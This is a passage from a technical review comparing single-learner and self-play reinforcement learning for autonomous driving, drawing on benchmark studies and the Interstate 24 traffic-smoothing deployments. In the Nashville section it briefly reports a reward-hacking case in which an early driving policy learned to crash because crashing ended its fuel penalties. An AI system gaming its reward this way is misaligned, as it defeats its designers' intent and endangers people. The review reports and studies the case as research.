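Two other studies from 2026 come closer to changing only the number of learning cars than Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison does. One found practically no difference between the strategies, and the other found a modest advantage for self-play.

### One learner or up to eleven

*DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the electronics and car company Xiaomi, includes DriveRL, a driving policy with 5.7 million parameters that learns from scratch with PPO. Each 22-second training episode starts from a recorded scene in nuPlan, one of the benchmarks used for GIGAFLOW. The policy receives the exact positions of other road users, not camera images.

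In the standard version, only one car learns. The surrounding vehicles replay their recorded movements in half the scenes and follow the IDM in the other half. In the self-play version, the same network also drives up to ten nearby cars, each with its own observations and goal. The rest of the traffic still replays recordings or follows the IDM, so the self-play cars also train among cars that the network doesn't drive.

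The researchers tested each policy in one car on three sets of nuPlan scenes, with 1,118 scenes in Val14, 272 in Test14-hard and 261 in Test14-random. They ran each set twice, once with replayed traffic and once with IDM traffic. Scores run from 0 to 100 and cover safety, progress, comfort and compliance with some traffic rules.

| Test | One learner | Self-play | Self-play with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
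| Val14, replayed traffic | 95.16 | 95.09 | 95.15 |
| Val14, IDM traffic | 94.25 | 93.92 | 93.74 |
| Test14-hard, replayed traffic | 89.97 | 90.04 | 88.90 |
| Test14-hard, IDM traffic | 89.18 | 88.96 | 87.47 |
| Test14-random, replayed traffic | 94.50 | 95.04 | 93.70 |
| Test14-random, IDM traffic | 95.00 | 95.63 | 94.77 |
| Mean of the six | 93.01 | 93.11 | 92.29 |

The best self-play version leads in three tests and trails in three. Its largest lead is 0.63 points, on Test14-random with IDM traffic. That test has 261 drives, so a single drive falling from a perfect score to zero lowers the score by 0.38 points, and the lead amounts to fewer than two such drives. Letting the single-learner policy try 64 possible actions at each step before choosing one raised its mean by 0.56 points, more than five times the gap between the strategies.

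### What else differed between the runs

The single-learner policy trained for 2,400 updates on 196,608 parallel worlds, and the self-play policies for 4,800 updates on 49,152 worlds. At 110 time steps per update, the single learner trained on about 52 billion steps of simulated traffic (roughly 330 years), and self-play on half that, about 26 billion steps (roughly 165 years). But if all eleven learned cars supplied training data, self-play could have produced up to 286 billion steps of individual driving experience, 5.5 times the single learner's total.

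The training disturbances differed too. During the single learner's training, the car ahead sometimes braked suddenly. The best self-play run trained without this disturbance, and also without random noise in the car's motion or random gaps in its record of past observations. With all three switched on, self-play averaged 92.29, 0.72 points behind the single learner instead of 0.10 ahead.

*DriveZero* also reports self-play runs with data augmentation, which averaged 92.24 without the three disturbances and 92.40 with them. The disturbances therefore raised the mean by 0.16 points with augmentation, but lowered it by 0.82 points without augmentation. Augmentation may change how the disturbances affect learning, or the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The paper gives one run per version, so we can't tell which.

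The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. If the researchers chose checkpoints by these same test scores, the results are somewhat too high, especially for self-play, whose 93.11 is also the best of four versions. The data suggest that the two strategies perform about equally well on nuPlan, but they don't show which is slightly better.

### Why nuPlan may hide a difference

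Xiaomi's researchers think self-play gains little on nuPlan because the benchmark's IDM traffic doesn't reward more natural interaction. They still use self-play to train the policy for their small fleet of real vehicles, arguing that scripted and replayed cars don't respond as real drivers do. They demonstrated that policy on a crowded city road but report no road test of a single-learner policy for comparison.

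Their explanation fits the best-response account. The single learner was tested in the same two kinds of traffic it had trained in, so self-play could do little better than tie. The tie is little evidence of how the two methods would compare in other traffic.

The benchmark also gives the tested car little chance to negotiate with other road users. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, the IDM cars start at their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the center of their lanes. They can slow down for the tested car but don't move over for it. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths even in the reactive tests, because their behavior is hard to model. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that considers just 15 ways of following the lane and checks each for collisions beats several learned planners on Val14.

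nuPlan can even penalize better driving. Its score ignores red lights, so Xiaomi's researchers measured red-light violations separately. In another set of runs, adding a reward term for obeying traffic lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores fell, by an average of 1.9 points. That is almost 20 times the gap between one learner and self-play.

### A camera policy that learns from its own mistakes

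Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, compared the strategies for a policy that plans a path from camera images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws a simplified world of boxes and strips from each car's point of view. Reinforcement learning from images would have taken too much computing, so they first trained a small teacher policy that receives exact positions. They then trained a larger student policy to imitate the teacher using images.

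Plain imitation, or behavior cloning, never trains the student on the situations that its own driving leads to. If the student drifts half a meter toward the curb, it may never have practiced steering back, and it can drift further. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, avoids this by having the student drive during training while the teacher provides the correct response to each situation the student reaches:

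$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim d_\theta}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(S),\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's network weights, $d_\theta$ is the distribution of situations that the student's driving produces, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the student's planned path is from the teacher's. To get the teacher's path, the simulator copies the current scene and lets the teacher drive from there for four seconds. Early in training the teacher also does much of the actual driving, but its share falls to zero over the first 125 million steps.

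In ordinary DAgger, the student drives one car, while in self-play DAgger it drives all the vehicles, and each vehicle supplies training examples. After 150 million steps, Rowe and colleagues adapted the network's image-processing part to real camera images and left the planning part unchanged.

They tested the students in HUGSIM, which reconstructs real streets as photorealistic scenes. Its score multiplies the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort. The other road users become more hostile to the tested car as the level rises from easy to extreme.

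| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play DAgger | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| DAgger with one car | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| Behavior cloning | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |

The averages are below the simple means of the four levels, probably because the levels contain different numbers of scenes. DAgger with one car accounts for 11.5 of the 14.6 points that separate self-play DAgger from behavior cloning. Letting the student experience its own mistakes therefore mattered much more than having it drive the other cars.

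Self-play's lead comes from the easy and medium levels. The two versions tie on the extreme level, and the single-car version leads by two points on the hard level. The benchmark has 345 scenes, or about 86 per level on average, so that two-point gap could come from fewer than two scenes.

Rowe and colleagues give only one score per method, so it isn't clear how much another training run would change the ranking. The adaptation to real images adds uncertainty, because leaving out one part of it lowered the self-play student's average from 33.2 to 18.5. But self-play was also ahead before the adaptation, in 1,000 new Gigapixel scenes with replayed traffic.

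### More examples or better ones?

Rowe and colleagues give two reasons for self-play's advantage. First, it produces more data. If the student drives 20 cars, each time step yields 20 examples instead of one, although the examples overlap because the cars share a scene. Second, cars driven by the student get into situations with each other that are rare in recordings.

Rowe and colleagues' plot of the students' progress may not show whether self-play leads because it provides more examples or better ones. The plot compares the students after the same number of "agent steps". If an agent step is one time step for one learned car, both students had seen equally many examples at each point, and self-play's lead would have to come from better examples. But Rowe and colleagues cite the extra data as one reason for this lead, so equal agent steps may not mean equal numbers of examples.

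Two experiments could separate the effect of richer interaction from the effect of more data. If the student drove all the cars but learned from only one, any remaining advantage over ordinary DAgger would come from the richer interaction. To measure the effect of more data, the researchers could run the single-car version in enough extra scenes to match the number of examples.

The appendix describes only one teacher, which learned by self-play for 25 billion steps while 10% of the cars replayed recordings. Both students therefore seem to have imitated the same teacher, although Rowe and colleagues don't state this outright. The student that drove one car would then have learned its maneuvers from a policy that had trained among copies of itself. The three-point gap measures the effect of having more cars learn at the imitation stage, not the difference between self-play and a system built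 entirely by single-agent training.

### A third comparison

*MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) trains a large vision-language model to plan a car's path. Its reinforcement learning needs no separate simulator because the model predicts how the scene will develop. The paper compares training in which the model plans only for the tested car with training in which it also plans for nearby cars. In the table, a "planner" is the part of the network that outputs a path, and the diversity reward encourages planners to drive differently from one another.

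| Version | Plans for the tested car only | Plans for nearby cars too |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 80.4 | 82.1 |
| Several planners | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Several planners, diversity reward | 82.6 | 85.2 |

These driving scores are from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Planning for other cars raised the score by 1.6 to 2.6 points in all three rows. With one planner, the share of successful routes rose from 59.8% to 62.0%, which is about five more routes.

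Variety helped about as much as self-play. The version with several planners and the diversity reward scored 82.6 without planning for any other car, slightly more than self-play with one planner. The reward also isn't fully matched across the columns, because it sums the results of all the cars the model plans for. Even so, the consistent gains are moderate evidence that training with several cars makes an individual car drive better.

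### How the test traffic can pick the winner

All three studies tested one learned car among vehicles that didn't run its policy. In the earlier notation, they compared $J(\pi_{\text{one}}, \sigma)$ with $J(\pi_{\text{many}}, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the benchmark's traffic. A company that plans to install the policy in a whole fleet also needs $J(\pi_{\text{one}}, \pi_{\text{one}})$ and $J(\pi_{\text{many}}, \pi_{\text{many}})$, which none of the studies measured. For example, DriveRL's nuPlan scores would be the same even if copies of its single-learner policy often crashed into each other.

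The surrounding traffic can change scores a great deal even when only one car is tested. On Test14-random, the human driver's original path scores 94.03 when the other cars replay their recordings and 75.86 when they follow the IDM. The path suits what the other drivers actually did, and IDM cars behave differently. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similar problem for planners trained to imitate recorded traffic, which had difficulty adapting to IDM cars.

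Changing the surrounding traffic can also reverse a ranking. Distelzweig and colleagues compared the rule-based planner PDM with their fixed-reward self-play policy in randomly chosen ordinary scenes. PDM scored higher among IDM cars (63.9 to 58.1), but the self-play policy scored higher among cautious learned cars (52.3 to 47.7). Cornelisse and colleagues' single learners likewise lost their lead over self-play when copies replaced the replayed drivers.

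Hostile traffic biases scores in a different way. On HUGSIM's extreme level, a policy that imitated human drivers scored 32.5, while Rowe and colleagues' best self-play student scored 21.6. The imitator tended to drive fast, which let it outrun vehicles trying to hit it. The self-play student gave way to them and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, the imitator's collisions averaged 5.3 meters per second, compared with 1.9 for the self-play student, so the self-play student was arguably safer despite its lower score on the extreme level.

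More realistic traffic would allow a direct test of Xiaomi's explanation for its tie. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones that react in more varied and humanlike ways. If DriveRL's self-play version outperformed the other version there, the IDM traffic probably hid its advantage. Another tie would suggest that the extra learners hadn't helped much.

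### An evaluation that would settle the matter

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of fleet test that the matched studies lack. They trained a camera-based driving policy by self-play, then had copies of it drive all the vehicles at three traffic densities. On CARLA maps, the at-fault collision rate rose from 5.1% in light traffic to 6.3% in dense traffic. On road layouts from Waymo recordings, it rose from 0.2% with half the recorded road users to 0.6% with all of them.

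Yin and colleagues ran the same test on a self-play policy that received exact positions. It crashed less often than the camera policy on the CARLA maps, where both had trained, but more often on the Waymo layouts, where its crash rate was 1.5% with all the road users present. A fleet test should therefore include unfamiliar roads. The researchers didn't train a single-learner version, so their results can't show which strategy produces the better fleet.

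Wang and colleagues tested their self-play policies both in replayed traffic and in cross-play with policies from other training runs. They concluded that the improvement from adapting to a new city didn't depend on familiar partners. A decisive comparison would put single-learner and self-play policies through both kinds of test, along with these:

| Other cars in the test | What the result would show |
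|---|---|
| Replayed, IDM and humanlike learned cars | Which strategy makes the better individual car |
| Copies of the tested policy | Which makes the better fleet |
| The same strategy's policy from another training run | Whether the fleet depends on private conventions |
| The other strategy's policy | How two companies' fleets would mix |

Xiaomi could run part of the second test without new training, because its simulator can already assign a policy to ten nearby cars. The researchers would only have to load the trained single-learner policy into those cars.

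The test would need more scenes than nuPlan offers, because collisions are rare. If one policy crashes in 1% of drives and another in 2%, Val14's 1,118 scenes give only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,300 independent drives per policy, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 1.5% would take about 7,700.

Repeating the training would take more computing time. One DriveRL run takes 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, so five runs per strategy would take about 20,000 processor-hours if self-play runs take equally long. It would make sense to first test each existing policy among copies of itself. If the crash rate rises sharply for the single-learner policy but not for the self-play policy, their tie on nuPlan is a poor guide for fleets. If neither rate rises much, policy reuse may be good enough, and repeating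 the training would only be necessary to look for smaller differences.

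## What road deployments show

The clearest case of policy reuse on a real road is a November 2022 test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Researchers installed a policy trained with one learning car in about 100 cars and drove them in the morning rush hour. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, call it the largest test up to 2023 of automated cars designed to smooth traffic.

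The cars were meant to reduce stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows, stops and restarts for no visible reason, wasting fuel. The policy controlled only speed, and a human driver steered.

### One learner behind a recorded drive

The team trained the policy in a single-lane simulator. The front car repeats a drive recorded on Interstate 24, followed by the learning car and then 24 IDM cars. The team chose IDM settings that make small disturbances grow from car to car, so that the learning car has waves to smooth.

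They trained with single-agent PPO. The final reward at each time step was

$$r_t = 1 - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{plan}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_t^i - c_4 I_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's acceleration, $v_t$ its speed and $v_t^{\text{plan}}$ a target speed. $E_t^i$ is the fuel car $i$ is burning, and the sum covers the learner and the cars behind it. $I_t$ is 1 when the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty on large gaps, the learner could save the most fuel by stopping.

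The researchers arrived at this reward by trial and error. The first version penalized only the learner's own fuel use, and the learner learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. The second added a gap penalty, but the crashes continued, and even when the learner saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third counted the fuel use of all 25 cars. The crashes stopped, and the group's fuel economy rose by 20%. In that version, the learner also looked further ahead and received the leader's recent speeds, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

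### What the policy could observe and do

The version of the policy used on the road adjusted two adaptive cruise control settings, the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). This gave it less control than setting the acceleration directly, but it let the team use nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

The network received the car's speed, its recent accelerations, the current cruise control settings and a signal indicating whether a vehicle was within about 80 meters ahead. The cruise control used the distance to that vehicle, but the network didn't receive it. A central server supplied the target speed, based on traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 meters. The cars didn't communicate with each other.

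Each car carried two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network alone had reduced the average speed from 72 mph to 52 mph or less.

Several safeguards limited the networks. Software kept the requested speed between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's average speed over the last second. The cruise control also kept its own safety functions. The test therefore shows little about how safe the learned behavior would be without these safeguards. DeepTraffic's safety system similarly hides conflicts between copies of the policy.

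### How often the copies met

On Monday of the test week, more than 80 cars ran ordinary cruise control and five tested the learned policy. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. On Wednesday and Thursday, more than 80 cars ran the learned policy, and ten others ran a test version. Jang and colleagues report that 100 cars ran the learned policy on Friday. The true number may be slightly lower, because *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a hand-designed controller that ran on one of the 100 test vehicles.

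According to the same paper, the researchers expected automated cars to make up 1% to 3% of traffic, with 30 to 100 human-driven cars around each one. If the automated cars were spread evenly, the vehicle directly ahead of one would be another copy only 1% to 3% of the time. The Nashville copies therefore had few chances to conflict with each other. They also never had to decide which car should merge first, the situation in which identical policies perform worst.

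Before the road test, the researchers ran simulations in which copies of the learned policy drove 4% of the cars, a higher share than on the road. The table compares this with traffic made up entirely of simulated human drivers, using one of the two versions of the target speed that the researchers tried.

| Traffic | Fuel economy, humans only | Fuel economy, 4% learned cars | Speed, humans only | Speed, 4% learned cars |
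|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg | 11.6 mph | 12.7 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg | 46.0 mpg | 40.1 mph | 39.3 mph |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg | 71.9 mph | 72.1 mph |

The gain is large only when there is a traffic wave to smooth. In another simulation, based on a congested drive on Interstate 24, fuel economy rose by 9.1%.

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) varied the share of cars running copies of a policy. They used a related policy that set acceleration directly and was not used in the 100-car test. Averaged over six recorded drives, fuel economy improved by 11.1% when 4% of the cars ran the policy and by 16.6% when 10% did. When other cars could change lanes, the gains were 9.2% and 13.8%.

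More copies therefore helped, at least up to 10% of cars. Each copy smooths the traffic that reaches the next, which makes the next one's task easier. The gain per copy shrank, but that could simply be because the first copies leave smaller waves for the rest to smooth. The larger gaps can also reduce the number of cars that get through. In the drive with the most stop-and-go traffic, with copies driving 4% of the cars and lane changes allowed, fuel economy improved by 15%, but about 5% fewer cars got through.

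### What the cameras recorded

The test took place on a 4.2-mile stretch of highway with 276 cameras, which let the researchers track the surrounding traffic as well as their own cars. They compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles farther back, because they couldn't measure what the same traffic would have done without the learned policy, and traffic varied too much from day to day to compare mornings fairly.

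Vehicles close behind the automated cars varied less in speed and burned less fuel per second. In the slower traffic on Friday, the researchers' measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 meters and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 meters back. Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was smoothing traffic, but they describe the analysis as preliminary.

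Traffic density could also explain why vehicles near the automated cars burned less fuel per second. Suppose there are always 50 human-driven cars between one automated car and the next in the same lane. In a jam with 10 meters of road per car, 30 of them are within 300 meters of the automated car ahead, compared with only six in free-flowing traffic with 50 meters per car. The nearby group therefore contains more jammed traffic, which is slower and burns less fuel per second, even if the policy has no effect. Vehicles close behind the automated cars were in fact slower on average. Comparing fuel per mile among vehicles in equally dense traffic would be more convincing.

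The measurements also cover two days when the server that supplied target speeds had trouble. It was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Such a failure can affect every car in a fleet at once, regardless of how the policy was trained.

### Why only one car learned

Jang and colleagues explain why they used a simple simulator but don't argue that single-agent training is better than joint training. Simulating the whole highway would have meant modeling hundreds or thousands of interacting vehicles and carefully tuning how they follow each other and change lanes. Replaying recorded drives in one lane was much faster and needed no such tuning. Each training simulation had only one automated car, so single-agent training was the natural choice.

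The team had previously tried joint training in a simulation of Interstate 210 in California, with automated cars making up 10% of traffic. When traffic ahead was slowed to 5 meters per second, the policy cut average fuel consumption by 25% without reducing the flow of vehicles. It also saved fuel at shares of automated cars not used in training. These results can't be compared with the 9.1% gain from the single-agent policy, because the road, the waves and the share of automated cars were all different.

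Lichtlé and colleagues suggest joint training as future work. They think it could make the policy more robust when automated cars interact, and might let the cars cooperate.

The Nashville test shows that a policy trained with one learner can run in about 100 cars in real rush-hour traffic. It didn't include a jointly trained policy, so it can't show which strategy smooths traffic better. The researchers could first compare the two in simulation without much computing, since training the related policy took about six hours on 90 processor cores. Their evaluations already put eight automated cars in one line of 200, so they could train all eight together and then test both policies on the same recorded drives.

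### Four copies close together

An earlier, smaller test put cars running the same policy much closer together. In August 2021, the team drove a line of 11 cars on Interstate 24 (Lichtlé, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2024, *From Sim to Real*). Four ran copies of a learned policy, with one human-driven car between each of them and the next. These four made up 36% of the line at the start, but other traffic later cut in and out.

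All three runs with this policy went smoothly, and the cars' speeds closely matched the simulation. The researchers then simulated a car using the policy to follow the drives recorded during the test. Its fuel economy was 8% better than that of a car using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and the cars behind it had small gains. Traffic was light that day, so there was little to smooth. The test was also too small to reveal rare conflicts, with four cars on one morning, and a separate safety controller could override the policy.

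This policy's reward counted only its own car's fuel, but in simulation the policy still reduced the average fuel use of the cars behind it by about 10%. Including other cars' fuel in the reward may therefore matter less than the sequence of rewards in the later project suggests.

At high speed, with gaps above 150 meters, the policy began to slow down when it should have caught up with the car ahead. This fault had nothing to do with using copies of one policy. Training penalized the policy for falling more than 120 meters behind, so it soon stopped encountering such gaps and lost the ability to handle them. On a real highway, a gap that large can open suddenly when the car ahead changes lanes. The radar also reports 250 meters when it stops detecting that car. The researchers added a rule that makes the car accelerate when the gap is too large.

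Joint training in the same single-lane simulator would probably not have fixed this fault, because no vehicle could change lanes there. A more varied simulation could have exposed it even with only one learner.

### Speed-limit signs that learned together

Jointly trained agents have also controlled speed limit signs on Interstate 24 since March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the electronic signs along 17 miles of the highway, 34 for westbound traffic and 33 for eastbound. Each sign is an agent that chooses a speed limit between 30 and 70 mph every 30 seconds, to slow drivers gradually before they reach a jam.

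The researchers used MAPPO to train eight simulated signs together with one shared network, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the speed limits. They tested the policy on 34 simulated westbound signs before installing it in all 67 real ones. Even this jointly trained policy was therefore copied to many more signs than it was trained on.

Coordinating the signs is easier than coordinating merging cars, which act at the same moment. The signs act one at a time in a fixed order, starting with the one farthest down the road, and each sign's observation includes its downstream neighbor's action.

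Fixed rules also restrict the speed limits the signs can show. One prevents a sign from showing a limit more than 10 mph above the next sign's, so drivers never face a sudden drop. Others correct limits that don't match the traffic speed or exceed the legal maximum. The table shows how often the policy's choice needed no correction. It excludes ten signs on stretches with a lower maximum.

| Direction | Whole day | Peak hours |
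|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 98.4% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound | 97.5% | 86.6% |

The whole-day figures make the network look better than it does in heavy traffic, because the choice for each sign is easy when the road is clear. During the eastbound peak, the rules overrode more than one in eight of the network's choices. The figures also don't count the 10 mph rule as a correction, because it removes forbidden options before the network chooses.

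Zhang and colleagues show that a jointly trained policy can run continuously on public infrastructure, but they leave its effect on crashes and travel times to later work. Their result also provides little evidence about whether cars drive better when they are trained together or when they reuse one policy, because the policy controls road signs. Signs can't collide, and a poor setting on one sign affects traffic only through drivers, who may ignore it.

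### When identical robotaxis meet

Robotaxi fleets provide more direct evidence because many cars with the same driving software share streets, charging sites and parking lots. In 2024, Waymo's cars kept honking at each other in their own parking lots, and the company told CBS News that it had updated the software to reduce the noise.

The incident is only an analogy for policy reuse, because a robotaxi's software is far more than a single network trained by reinforcement learning. The incident also does not show that joint training would have prevented the problem. A simulation of a full parking lot might have revealed it without any learning.

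More serious trouble between copies might not be noticeable in a fleet's crash statistics. Suppose 2% of a robotaxi's encounters are with cars from its own fleet, and each of these is five times as likely to end in a collision as an encounter with another driver. The fleet's overall collision rate would be only 8% higher than if all encounters were equally risky. To find such a problem, an operator would have to report encounters between its own cars separately, including standoffs and hard braking as well as collisions.

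When two cars from the same fleet meet, their operator can change how both cars behave with one update, as Waymo did. That doesn't help when two companies' cars behave in incompatible ways.

### What companies say about self-play

Some companies now use self-play to prepare vehicles for the road. Xiaomi chose self-play for its small fleet of real cars. The self-driving truck company PlusAI gives its own account of self-play in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article on its website.

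PlusAI says it trains simulated drivers by letting them interact, each with its own goals and strict limits on collisions and leaving the road. It then uses them as traffic for its truck software, SuperDrive, to practice in. The company extended earlier self-play methods from cars on local streets to heavy trucks on highways, where a driver has to prepare for a merge or exit well in advance. To create difficult situations, it might order 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time.

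PlusAI says yielding to merging vehicles emerged without anyone programming it. The company also says SuperDrive's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but the article gives no crash rates or other road results to support this.

The article also doesn't compare self-play with single-agent training. PlusAI says self-play mainly supplies better traffic for the truck software to learn from, and the software also learns from more than 7 million miles of human driving. This is closer to training one driver among skilled partners than to installing a self-play network in every truck. On the road, a separate safety layer checks the planned paths before the truck follows one, so even a good safety record wouldn't show how much self-play had contributed.
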